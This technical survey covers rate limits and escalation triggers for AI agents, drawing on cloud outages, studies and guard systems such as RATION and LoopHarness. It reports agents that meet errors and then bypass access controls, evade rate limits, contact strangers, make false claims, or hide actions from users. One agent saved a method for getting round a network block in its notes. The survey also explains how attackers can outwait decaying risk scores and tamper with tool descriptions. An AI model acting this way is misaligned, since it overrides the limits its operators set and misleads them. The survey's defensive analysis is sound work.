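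Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover. In some larger ones, the programs that make up Service Control all restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on, because they had no randomised exponential backoff. Google's handbook recommends always using it. In the Iowa region, recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers restored service there by limiting how fast new copies of the program could start and sending some of the traffic to other databases.

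Google promised to check that all its systems use randomised backoff and to roll out such data changes gradually. It also plans to make Service Control fail open, like the rate limits on Amazon's gateway, so that requests go through when the check fails. This suits quotas, but a control meant to restrict agents needs a safer fallback, such as a small fixed allowance and no irreversible actions until the check works again.

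### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted much longer than the fault that started it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use. These are the main events for EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers:

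| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses, but EC2 still can't start new servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of the control system |
| 5:28 a.m. | Some new servers start again |
| 10:36 a.m. | The backlog of network settings clears |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the limits |
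| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 works normally |

The control system can use a physical server for new customers only if it has a valid lease, a temporary record that it is in charge of that server. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It closely resembles the metastable failures in Huang and colleagues' survey, because the overload continued after its cause had gone.

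AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several other steps for nearly two hours before limiting the incoming work. All the leases were back 74 minutes later. In the meantime, many customers who tried to start a server got a request-limit error, even if they had not asked for more than usual.

In the same outage, a safety mechanism removed healthy capacity. AWS's load balancers, which share out traffic between servers, check each server and stop using any that fail. Some new servers failed these checks only because their network settings had not arrived yet. They alternated between passing and failing, and the extra work slowed down the checking system, which then began to take whole groups of servers out of use. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off this automatic removal, which brought the healthy servers back.

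Afterwards, AWS promised a "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail. This rate limit applies to the automation rather than its customers, and it answers part of the objection to circuit breakers. AWS also said it would use queue length to limit the work entering the system that distributes network settings, and would test how the lease system recovers. A queue-based limit tightens as work piles up, so it can respond to an overload that a fixed limit on requests per second would miss.

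### When the client is an agent

An ordinary program repeats the same call after a failure. An agent's runtime may do this too, but when it stops retrying, it returns the error to the model, which can rewrite the request, choose another tool or start a sub-agent. The model therefore adds another layer of retries. If the model tries five plans and each leads to 64 database calls, one task produces 320 calls.

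A retry budget that counts repeated calls would treat a reworded search as a new request, and a limit on each tool would start counting from zero when the agent switches tools. It makes more sense to count failures for each task, across every plan the agent tries. The count should also cover the services behind the tools, since two tools may depend on the same database.

Switching tools also moves the load to other services. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that throttling at a single point can protect one component while overloading others. If 1,000 agents lose access to a search service and all switch to the same backup, the backup may fail too. Some workarounds are also unsafe, for instance when an agent takes a route it was not supposed to use.

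Replanning also makes duplicate actions more likely. Suppose an agent makes a payment and the reply gets lost. If the runtime repeats the call with the same reference number, the payment service can recognise the duplicate, but if the model writes a new request with a new reference, the service may pay twice. The runtime should therefore check whether the first payment went through before it lets the model try again.

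The pause while a model generates its next step spreads out calls a little, as jitter does, but nothing makes that pause grow after each failure, so the runtime still has to enforce backoff. Each new plan also needs another call to the model with the whole history, which adds to the load on the model provider.

An HTTP 429 error doesn't prove that an agent has sent too many requests, because a fault at the provider can also cause one. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted Google's Gemini models for 1 hour and 58 minutes and also affected products for customer-service agents, according to Google Cloud (2026). Customers who paid by use mostly received 429 errors, while those with reserved capacity received HTTP 503, which means that a service is unavailable. The right response to either error was to wait. The runtime has to handle the wait itself, because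 an agent cannot replan while its model is unavailable.

Operators can also decide in advance which work to drop first. Google gives every request one of four levels of importance, and overloaded servers refuse the least important requests first. By default, a request passes its level on to any further requests it triggers. A company could give its overnight agents a low level, which their sub-agents would inherit, so that an overload would stop this work before it affected customers. During its October outage, AWS similarly slowed background jobs to keep capacity for requests that someone was waiting for.

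### Load tests for agents

Huang and colleagues' database experiment used clients that repeat the same request, so its thresholds do not apply to agents that replan. Chen and colleagues' test of *Bounded Autonomy* is more relevant because it gave agents up to four false timeout errors. But an attacker caused those errors, regardless of how many requests the agents sent. In a real overload, each agent's retries make further errors more likely for all the others.

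A useful load test would run many live agents against a shared service instead of replaying recorded traffic. Google recommends increasing the load, both gradually and suddenly, until the service breaks, and then returning to the normal load to see whether it recovers without help. For agents, the test should also record how many calls each task makes, which other tools the agents turn to, and whether they repeat any irreversible actions.

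The controls also need testing, because code that rarely runs often doesn't work. Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to exercise the code that handles it. A company with many agents could similarly make a small share of their tool calls fail on purpose, limiting this to tools whose actions it can reverse.

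## What agents do when a limit stops them

When a limit blocks an agent's call, the agent may wait and try again, or stop and tell the user. It may also look for another way to finish the task, which can be riskier than the blocked call.

### The Agent Meltdowns experiment

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) from Cornell University tested how agents respond to harmless errors when no attacker is involved. They gave each agent a simple task, such as summarising a file, in an isolated environment where they could simulate errors. They call unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error an "accidental meltdown".

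Four of the seven errors were on the agent's own machine: a missing file, a missing software component, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a protected file that required administrator rights. The other three were on the web: a page that didn't exist, a page that arrived incomplete, and a rate limit.

The main experiment tested four agent systems (Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code) and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with GPT-5 used most. A small pilot also tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, with an average of two such behaviours in each of these runs. Agents searched through unrelated files, bypassed access controls, emailed strangers and made false claims about their results.

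Agents omitted about half of these behaviours from their final report to the user. Some were only plans or failed attempts, but agents also omitted 41% of the ones they had carried out.

More capable models were not safer. Five of the 13 kinds of behaviour, including bypassing website access controls, became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not reduce meltdowns either.

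In the Claude Code pilot, half of the 80 runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches the user's goal. These runs had 52 unsafe behaviours, compared with 39 in the normal runs. In one of them, the agent stopped and noted that the network was blocking a site. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it got round the block and saved the method in its notes for later sessions.

### When the error was a rate limit

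In the HTTP 429 scenario, a user asks the agent to analyse a data file at a web address that returns a rate-limit error. The meltdown rate was 91.7% across 180 runs, the highest of the seven scenarios. The lowest was 10.6%, in the scenario with a missing software component.

The table shows how many of the 18 GPT-5 runs with each agent system included each behaviour at medium or high severity. A run can count in several rows.

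| Behaviour | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round the limit, or retrying repeatedly | 11 | 2 | 17 | 14 |
| Searching widely for other copies of the data | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakening the security of the connection | 13 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Contacting a third party, or preparing to | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| False or unsupported claims | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Showing the user personal data found online | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
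| Advising the user to weaken a protection | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first behaviour was the most common, in 44 of the 72 runs, but it includes both agents that kept sending the same request and agents that found another route past the limit. Repeating a request adds to the load on the service, as in an ordinary retry storm, but doesn't get past the limit as long as the service keeps refusing. The counts don't separate the two groups, so the share of agents that evaded the limit was probably lower than the table suggests.

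Codex rarely tried to get around the limit, but it made false or unsupported claims in 14 of its 18 runs. This category includes saying that a file does not exist when the agent cannot check. An agent can therefore respect a limit and still mislead the user about why the task failed.

In one run with Magentic-One, the agent reloaded the page several times. It then looked for copies of the file elsewhere and used an outside service to read other parts of the website, where it found the owner's CV, which included an email address. It sent the owner an unsolicited request for the data, then searched the owner's public code until the run ended. The email tool only simulated sending, and the researchers checked the network connections and found no real contact with third parties.

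An agent with enough access may also try to change the limit itself, as The AI Scientist did with its time limit.

### How reliable the figures are

GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, graded the runs. In a sample of 260 behaviours, its labels matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time for the kind of behaviour and 89.2% of the time for severity. It also rarely labelled ordinary work as a meltdown. In 406 successful runs without a simulated error, it found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

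A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 150 of the runs that the first model had labeled meltdowns and agreed in 82% of cases. If that share held for all the runs labeled meltdowns, the overall meltdown rate would fall from 64.9% to about 53%, not counting any meltdowns that the first model missed.

The rate for the 429 scenario is less certain. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe behaviour in only 11.1% of runs of the same scenario without a defence, and in none with the paper's own defence. The 91.7% figure should therefore not be taken as the usual rate for agents that hit a rate limit.

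The experiment also covered only seven errors, with one in each run. In a real outage, an agent may meet a rate limit, a timeout and a missing page within the same task. Jha and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what can happen. This is reasonable for the kinds of behaviour, since a wider test would probably find more. But the results give little indication of how often meltdowns happen in everyday use, because all 2,000 runs included an error.

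### Longer runs and step caps

Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer than those without one. In the 429 scenario, Claw Code took about twice as many steps as usual when it behaved safely and about six times as many when it did not. A cap on steps might therefore stop an agent before it does something unsafe.

Jha and colleagues used their recorded runs to estimate the effect of four caps:

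| Maximum steps | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

None of these caps works well. A cap of five steps prevents half the meltdowns but interrupts more than a third of the runs that would have succeeded. A cap of 20 interrupts few such runs but prevents hardly any meltdowns. The caps may interrupt more successful runs than these figures show, because the last column leaves out agents that meet an error, recover safely and finish the task. The analysis is preliminary, though, and a cap based on the normal length of each task might do better than the same cap for every task.

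A step cap also misses agents that fail quickly. In the 429 scenario, Codex's meltdown runs were about 60% shorter than its error-free runs, probably because it gave up early and made an unsupported claim.

Another option would be to start counting steps only after a refusal. Once the runtime refuses a call, it could allow the agent three more steps and then require a report to the user. Tasks without a refusal would never reach this cap. Since the next step could be harmful, the runtime could also restrict those three steps to reading files the agent already has and writing the report. Jha and colleagues did not test such a cap.

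### How the delivery of an error changes the response

A model normally receives an error as part of a tool's result. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether they respond better when the same error arrives in another form.

In the final design, the failed call stays in the conversation, and the software repeats the error in a new message, placed where a user's message would normally go, with a sentence of guidance. For a permanent refusal, the guidance is that neither retrying nor changing the request will help and that the model should tell the user what happened.

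The researchers tried this on a coding agent, Qwen Code, with two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model had six tasks in which it had to fetch data, write the results to a file and check them. The data service refused every request because the agent lacked an access token, so any results file had to be made up. Each form of the error had 12 runs:

| Outcome | Error in the tool's result only | Error repeated in a new message, with guidance |
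|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the problem | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 (8B) and 3.8 (32B) | 1 |
| Runs with a made-up results file | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The figure of seven is generous, because it comes from a keyword search of the final messages. When the researchers read those seven messages, they found that in one the agent claimed the tests had passed, and in another it only listed possible causes. In two more, the agent reported the error but left a made-up file behind.

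The difference is large, but 12 runs per form is a small sample. The test also changed the position of the error and added guidance at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped. Another experiment, with 60 conversations for each combination of model, form and type of error, suggests that both matter:

- Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after a permanent error in all 60 cases, even when the text told it not to call any tool again. When a new user message followed the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.
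- Qwen2.5-7B always stopped correctly when the error was in the tool's result. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message without guidance, it stopped in only 30% of cases.

The models tended to give up too soon on temporary errors. Five of the six models in the first study retried the call in at most 37% of cases when the error was in the tool's result. All six retried every time when the user's message included guidance.

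Woo and colleagues' software treats a rate limit as a temporary error and sends the model guidance that repeating the same call should work. The guidance doesn't mention waiting, and an agent that follows it immediately will probably hit the limit again, so the guidance needs changing before anyone uses it for rate limits. Woo and colleagues recommend giving it only for calls that are safe to repeat, to avoid duplicate actions.

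Copying a tool's error text into a user message also creates a security risk. Models tend to give more weight to the user's messages than to a tool's output, so an attacker who controls the error text could gain influence over the agent. A runtime can reduce this risk by writing the message itself instead of quoting the outside service.

### What to put in a refusal

Small changes in the wording of a rate-limit message can have a large effect on whether agents recover, even with recent models. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compared two messages in 24 rate-limit scenarios with five GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra. When the message was "Wait before retrying.", agents recovered in 6% of trials, and most trials ended without another tool call. When the message specified a wait of a few seconds and the tool to call again, agents recovered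 in 88%.

The clearer message did not cause many retries, since agents made an average of 1.42 tool calls per trial. It added both the waiting time and the name of the tool, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, recommends that services refuse excess requests with HTTP 429, a fixed error code that software can recognise, and include the time to wait if possible. If the service gives no time, the client must back off instead of retrying at once. The paper does not test this advice on waiting times.

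*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) advises designers of runtimes to base the response on the length of the wait. If the wait is a minute or less, the runtime should wait for the stated time, retry within a small budget and tell the user what it is doing. If it is longer, the runtime should switch to an alternative or stop, rather than wait silently, and tell the user when to try again. If the user's subscription allowance has run out, the runtime should never retry, but should move to another account or a backup if there is one.

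Switching accounts may be reasonable when a limit protects a provider's capacity or reflects what a customer has paid for, but it would defeat a safety limit. An agent can't tell from a bare HTTP 429 error which kind of limit it has hit, so the refusal should include the reason and whether the agent may use another route.

The evidence for each part of a refusal differs:

| Part of the refusal | Evidence |
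|---|---|
| The tool to call again and roughly how long to wait | Tested on rate limits, with 24 scenarios and five models |
| An instruction to stop and tell the user | Tested on permanent refusals, with two small models and 12 runs per form |
| An exact waiting time | Advice in *OpenPort Protocol* |
| The reason for the limit and a ban on other routes | An inference from the behaviour in *Agent Meltdowns* |

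For a cool-down on deletions, a refusal with all four parts might read: "A safety limit has paused file deletions for five minutes. The system is working normally. Do not delete files in any other way. You can call the deletion tool again at 14:05, or stop now and tell the user which files remain." This example would need testing with the models that will receive it.

For short waits, the runtime can queue the call, as a leaky bucket does, and return the result a few seconds late instead of sending a refusal. The model then has no error to work around. Queuing is safest for calls that only read data.

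A well-written refusal makes a bad reaction from the agent less likely but can't rule one out, so the runtime still has to block other routes to the same action. The runtime should also notify the user directly when it refuses a call, since the agent may leave this out of its report.

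## Detecting escalation

An escalation-triggered slowdown depends on its trigger, the rule for deciding from an agent's measured behaviour when to slow or pause it. A trigger that is too sensitive keeps interrupting legitimate work until someone disables it, while one that isn't sensitive enough lets a failing agent do more damage before it is slowed or paused.

### What to measure

The runtime can measure an agent's behaviour without relying on the agent's own account. Each of the common signals can also rise for a harmless reason:

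| Signal | What a rise can mean | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | A runaway loop or a mass deletion | The agent reads many files at the start of a task |
| Refused actions | The agent is looking for a way round a block | A password has expired, so every call fails |
| New targets | A fault or a malicious prompt is spreading | A research task needs many websites |
| Scope | The agent is using tools or data outside its task | The task is larger than the user expected |
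| Risk score | The agent's actions are becoming more dangerous | The user has approved a large clean-up |

Refusals are a useful signal because an agent doing ordinary work should get few of them, but a counter that records only completed actions misses them. Growth in the model's input can also be a signal, as it was against padding attacks.

Counts do not reflect severity, as OpenAI found when it reviewed its training run. A risk score accounts for severity by giving each action a number, such as 0 for reading a public web page and 1 for deleting a backup. The score is only as accurate as the rules or model used to assign it.

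### From a measurement to an alarm

The simplest trigger compares the latest reading with a threshold. A moving average compares the mean of the last few readings instead, so one unusual reading has less effect. A cumulative sum adds up how far the readings exceed a reference level, k, and never falls below zero:

**S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)**

Here x_t is the latest reading, and the alarm goes off when the sum S_t reaches a chosen value. Readings below k bring the sum back down.

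Suppose an agent normally deletes about five temporary files a minute. In minute 3 it deletes 12, which is harmless. From minute 7 it deletes the wrong files, at eight or nine a minute. With a three-minute average and k = 6, the figures are:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 5 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
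| Moving average | – | – | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

The choice of threshold decides whether the harmless burst causes a false alarm and how many wrong files are gone before the real one:

| Alarm when | False alarm in minute 3 | Real alarm | Wrong files deleted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest count reaches 8 | Yes | Minute 7 | 8 |
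| Latest count reaches 13 | No | Never | No limit |
| Average reaches 7 | Yes | Minute 8 | 16 |
| Average reaches 8 | No | Minute 9 | 25 |
| Cumulative sum reaches 4 | Yes | Minute 8 | 16 |
| Cumulative sum reaches 7 | No | Minute 9 | 25 |
| Cumulative sum reaches 10 | No | Minute 11 | 42 |

Avoiding the false alarm with either the average or the cumulative sum delays detection of the real problem by one minute and nine files. Raising the cumulative sum's threshold from 7 to 10, as a margin against larger harmless bursts, delays it by another two minutes and 17 files. A threshold on the latest count can't separate the two events, because the count is higher in the harmless burst than in the real problem.

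The two methods perform equally well here, but they differ on smaller rises. If the agent had settled at seven deletions a minute, the average would never have reached 8, but the cumulative sum would have grown by one a minute and reached 7 in the seventh minute. A legitimate task that needs seven deletions a minute would set off the same alarm, however, so k has to suit the task.

False alarms add up over a long task. If a trigger has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of at least one. Developers should therefore choose thresholds based on the share of whole tasks that false alarms would interrupt.

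### ClawSentry's frequency rules

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, describe a gateway that checks the actions of coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. By default, it gives a session points for three patterns:

- at least 10 calls to one tool within five seconds (2 points)
- at least 20 calls to one tool within 60 seconds (at least 1 point)
- at least 60 calls in total within 60 seconds (at least 1 point)

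ClawSentry also counts recent high-risk events, which expired after five minutes in the tests. The session's score is the higher of the two results. It then enters a formula for the risk of each new action:

**risk = (0.40 × danger + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × distrust) × (1 + 0.70 × injection / 3)**

Danger is the highest of the ratings for the tool, its target and the command. Distrust depends on how far the operator trusts the agent and its workspace. Injection depends on signs that outside text is manipulating the agent. In the strict setting used for the tests, medium risk starts at 0.50, high at 1.20 and critical at 1.80.

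In ClawSentry, ten calls in five seconds add 0.50 to the risk score, which is enough for medium risk even if each call is harmless. For an action with a danger rating of 2 and no other points, the burst raises the score from 0.80 to 1.30, or from medium to high risk. An agent that opens ten files at once would trigger this rule, so the response has to be mild. The score mainly helps decide which actions a language model reviews, while separate rules can block clear cases. In one set of tests, ClawSentry handled 8,310 events and requested 1,150 of these reviews, a rate of 13.8%.

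The rules, like a rate limit, do not cap the total number of calls, so an agent that makes 19 evenly spaced calls a minute to one tool, and few other calls, never triggers them.

ClawSentry also records what each blocked action would have done and to which target, so it can recognise when the agent tries to reach the same result with a reworded command or another tool. It blocks clear repeats and sends doubtful ones for review.

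Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry with five combinations of agent and model on SkillsSafety, a set of 155 cases in which an agent uses a malicious add-on package. Attacks succeeded in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases without ClawSentry and in 9.1% to 15.0% with it. ClawSentry also reduced completion of the legitimate tasks in these cases by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points. With clean packages, agents completed 98.7% of tasks with ClawSentry and 100% without it. The attack rates without ClawSentry come from the benchmark's own paper, which several of the same researchers wrote. None of the attacks adapted to ClawSentry.

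Wang and colleagues removed other defenses in these tests but always left the frequency rules on, so the results do not show whether those rules help. Attack success rose from 12.7% to 19.3% without the memory of blocked actions, and to 23.7% without the check of packages before first use. Each figure comes from fewer than 60 cases, so the first increase amounts to about four attacks.

### Accumulated risk in RATION

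RATION, a defence built by Du and colleagues, compares an agent with past runs of similar tasks, whereas a fixed limit such as 10 calls in five seconds doesn't account for the agent's task. It keeps running totals of all tool calls, calls that change data or involve a third party, and tokens. The threshold for each total is the level that only 5% of past harmless runs exceeded.

RATION holds an agent's next call if it would exceed a threshold, and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies that threshold by 1.5 to avoid repeating the prompt at every step. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, and exceeds 150 after five interventions. RATION therefore interrupts the agent at widening intervals but, unlike a budget, doesn't cap the total.

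If a new task resembles past ones, it has about a 5% chance of exceeding any given threshold and up to a 15% chance of exceeding at least one of the three. The thresholds can still be fairly low because a false alarm adds only one extra exchange with the model. If each false alarm ended the task, this rate would be too high.

RATION also enforces rules that block a call outright. Before the task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend. Each type of task also has a list of permitted tools.

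On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the success rate of prompt-injection attacks (malicious instructions in text that the agent reads) from 38.7% to 16.5%. Under attack, agents completed 69.1% of their tasks with RATION and 65.7% without it. When there was no attack, they completed about 80% with or without the defence. On the other three benchmarks, RATION cut attack success from 47–63% to at most 1.4%. Those tests used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026.

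Du and colleagues also switched on the controls one at a time, using the AgentDyn benchmark and the telecom part of DTap:

| Controls switched on | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn | Attack success, DTap telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% |
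| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% |
| Also the thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection comes from the user's own limits. The thresholds from past runs stopped most of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn but also reduced the number of completed tasks. They stopped no further attacks in the telecom tests. Moving the thresholds to the 80th percentile, or to the highest value in any past run, changed attack success by less than half a percentage point.

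The thresholds may be more useful when nobody has attacked the agent, because the user's request gives little guidance on how to handle an unexpected error. Du and colleagues ran two scenarios from *Agent Meltdowns*. Undefended agents behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs when a web page didn't exist. The best of six other defences reduced this to 25.0%, and RATION reduced it to zero. RATION also prevented all unsafe runs in the HTTP 429 scenario. Agents using RATION completed all the tasks that contained no error.

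These samples appear small. The percentages are consistent with about 12 runs per defence in the missing-page scenario and 18 in the rate-limit scenario. If so, only two undefended runs were unsafe in the rate-limit scenario, and the fall to zero there could be due to chance. The missing-page result is much stronger.

In the telecom tests, attackers who used two automated methods to tune their text against RATION raised their success rate from 6.4% to between 12.0% and 15.7%. These attacks mostly worked by tampering with tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

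### DreamGuard's hold rule

RATION reacts to what an agent has already done. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to predict harm, using a small neural network trained on records of safe and unsafe runs. For each proposed action, the network estimates the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the run is building up to harm later.

The second estimate is noisy, so DreamGuard smooths it in two ways. One is the plain average of the last few values. The other is an exponential moving average, which gives older values less and less weight:

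**new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest risk**

If β is 0.8, a risk of 1 followed by zeros contributes 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13. DreamGuard combines both averages with the immediate risk into a score. It blocks the action if the immediate risk is high enough, holds it if the combined score is high enough, and otherwise allows it. A hold can therefore apply when the run as a whole looks dangerous but no single action does.

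Lin and colleagues set the threshold for a hold based on the share of whole runs it would interrupt. They take the highest combined score from each safe run and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With 100 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 96th score. About 5% of new runs of the same kind should then cause a false alarm.

That guarantee applies only to the same kind of run. On held-out runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action, and in 3.7% of safe runs. With the same thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose to 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks. On the benchmark with the 9.8% rate, DreamGuard intervened before the step with the first harmful action in only about a third of unsafe runs. The SafetyDrift percentages are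 also consistent with a test of only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, in which case one more false alarm would double the false-alarm rate.

The smoothing helped modestly. Without it, the detection rate on one benchmark fell from 77.2% to 70.1%, and the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 10.9%.

Lin and colleagues also connected DreamGuard to a live agent for 100 cases. DreamGuard handled 35 of the 48 unsafe cases safely, and the agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless ones. Without a guard, those numbers were nine and 49, and with the next-best guard they were 32 and 47. The researchers set the false-alarm target at 60% for this test, which made the thresholds far more sensitive than an operator would normally choose.

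A developer who has logs of similar tasks can set up RATION's counts without any examples of unsafe behaviour, and can explain each hold to a user ("this task has used more calls than 95% of similar ones"). DreamGuard needs labelled examples of harm and gives no such explanation, but it can intervene while the number of calls is still normal. Its averages fade within a few steps, so an agent can lower them by doing harmless work for a while, whereas RATION's totals never shrink during a task.

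### Why protection weakens over many rounds

Some agents run for days, repeatedly looking for new work, doing it, checking the result and saving notes for the next round. Most safeguards reset each round. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safeguard that works well for one round can therefore fail over many rounds.

If an attack gets through in a share ε of rounds, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one success in n rounds is:

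**1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ**

For a safeguard that is 95% effective, ε is 0.05. The chance of failure is 49% after 13 rounds and 51% after 14.

Independence is a strong assumption. As Wu and colleagues point out, a fixed filter that blocks a malicious message once will block it every time. In their tests, ordinary safeguards let 2.9% of attacks succeed within five rounds and 6.2% within ten. The figure was still 6.2% after 20 rounds; if rounds were independent, it would have been about 11%. The formula fits an attacker who keeps finding new approaches better than one who repeats the same approach.

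A second argument does not assume independence. Suppose an attacker spreads the parts of a harmful task over several rounds, and everything the monitor receives looks exactly as it would in legitimate work. Wu and colleagues prove that a monitor that keeps no memory between rounds, however capable, must then flag attacks and legitimate runs equally often. To catch 90% of these attacks, it would have to flag 90% of the legitimate runs.

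Keeping the same information for longer would not help in that case. The monitor needs evidence from another source, such as a record of what the operator authorised and when. Real attacks will rarely match legitimate work so perfectly, so the proof shows a limit on monitoring rather than how monitors usually perform.

### Waiting for a risk score to decay

One remedy is to carry the risk score over from one round to the next and let it fade, but an attacker can wait for it to drop. Suppose a suspicious event sets the score to 0.9, the score is multiplied by 0.8 each round, and the runtime blocks risky actions while it is at least 0.3. The score is 0.37 after four quiet rounds and 0.29 after five, so the attacker can then try again.

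In general, for a starting score ρ, a threshold θ and a decay factor γ, the number of rounds to wait is:

**⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1**

The brackets mean rounding down. The wait does not depend on how long the agent runs, so an attacker gets many more chances in a long run. Slowing the decay lengthens the wait only in proportion. The wait is 22 rounds with a factor of 0.95 and 110 rounds with 0.99, and 110 rounds take less than two hours for an agent that completes one every minute.

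LoopHarness, the system that Wu and colleagues built, switches the decay off after certain events. It updates the score once per round:

**Ξ_i = max(r_i, γ_i · Ξ_{i−1})**

Ξ_i is the score after round i, and r_i is the strongest evidence of an attack in that round. The factor γ_i is normally below 1, so the score fades. Once the agent or its inputs break one of the system's fixed rules, γ_i becomes 1 and the score cannot fall for the rest of the session. Violations include rejected work that comes back without new approval, altered memory, and a request for powers outside the agent's task.

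A high score alone does not stop the decay. The score also excludes how dangerous an action is and how uncertain a reviewing model is. Otherwise, a deletion the user had approved could restrict the agent for the rest of the session.

The rule keeps the strongest evidence and does not add up weaker signs. Ten rounds with a risk of 0.4 each leave the score at 0.4, whereas a cumulative sum with a reference level of 0.3 would reach 1.0. An attacker who causes only mild suspicion and breaks no fixed rule can also wait for the score to fade. The score alone would miss such cases, but LoopHarness has other checks for them.

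Wu and colleagues tested the three options with a starting score of 0.8, a decay factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5. The formula predicts a wait of two rounds. Each figure is the attack success rate in 200 runs:

| Risk score | After 1 quiet round | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh each round | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decays | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Does not decay | 0% | 0% | 0% |

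The result matches the formula exactly, which confirms that the software follows the rule. It is little evidence of how often real attackers would wait, because the researchers designed the attack around the decay.

### A bound on unauthorised actions

LoopHarness also limits how many irreversible actions an agent can take without authority. Some are easy to recognise, for instance because the agent lacks the required permission. Others comply with every written rule although the operator would not have wanted them, and only a reviewing model might catch them. Wu and colleagues prove that, on average:

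**unauthorised irreversible actions ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ**

B is a budget for suspicious irreversible actions, m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, and δ is the lowest chance that the reviewer catches a round containing an unauthorised action that complies with the rules.

The first part works like a budget, in that the system stops the agent when the count reaches B. At the last check before that, the count can be at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow before the next check. For the second part, if the reviewer catches each bad round with probability at least δ, it takes at most 1/δ bad rounds on average for the reviewer to catch one and stop the agent. Each round can contain up to m actions, which gives m/δ.

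With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 4 + 4 = 8 actions, however many rounds the agent runs. If the reviewer catches only one bad round in 20, the bound rises to 44.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and the number per round has a fixed limit.
- The reviewer's chance of catching a bad round never falls below δ, whatever has happened before, and a catch always stops the agent.
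- Nothing can lower the count of suspicious actions during the run, including a restart or restored memory.

A developer can build the gate and the count. The second assumption is the weakest, because an attacker may find a kind of action that the reviewer almost never catches. The first part of the bound holds even if the reviewer fails completely. Neither part depends on the non-decaying score, which limits how often a patient attacker gets another chance at a restricted action.

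### How LoopHarness performed

The main test used 1,000 attack runs, 200 for each of five kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of runs with no defence or with alternatives such as safeguards that reset each round, compared with 0.1% with LoopHarness. Agents using LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the corresponding clean tasks, compared with 97.4% without any defence.

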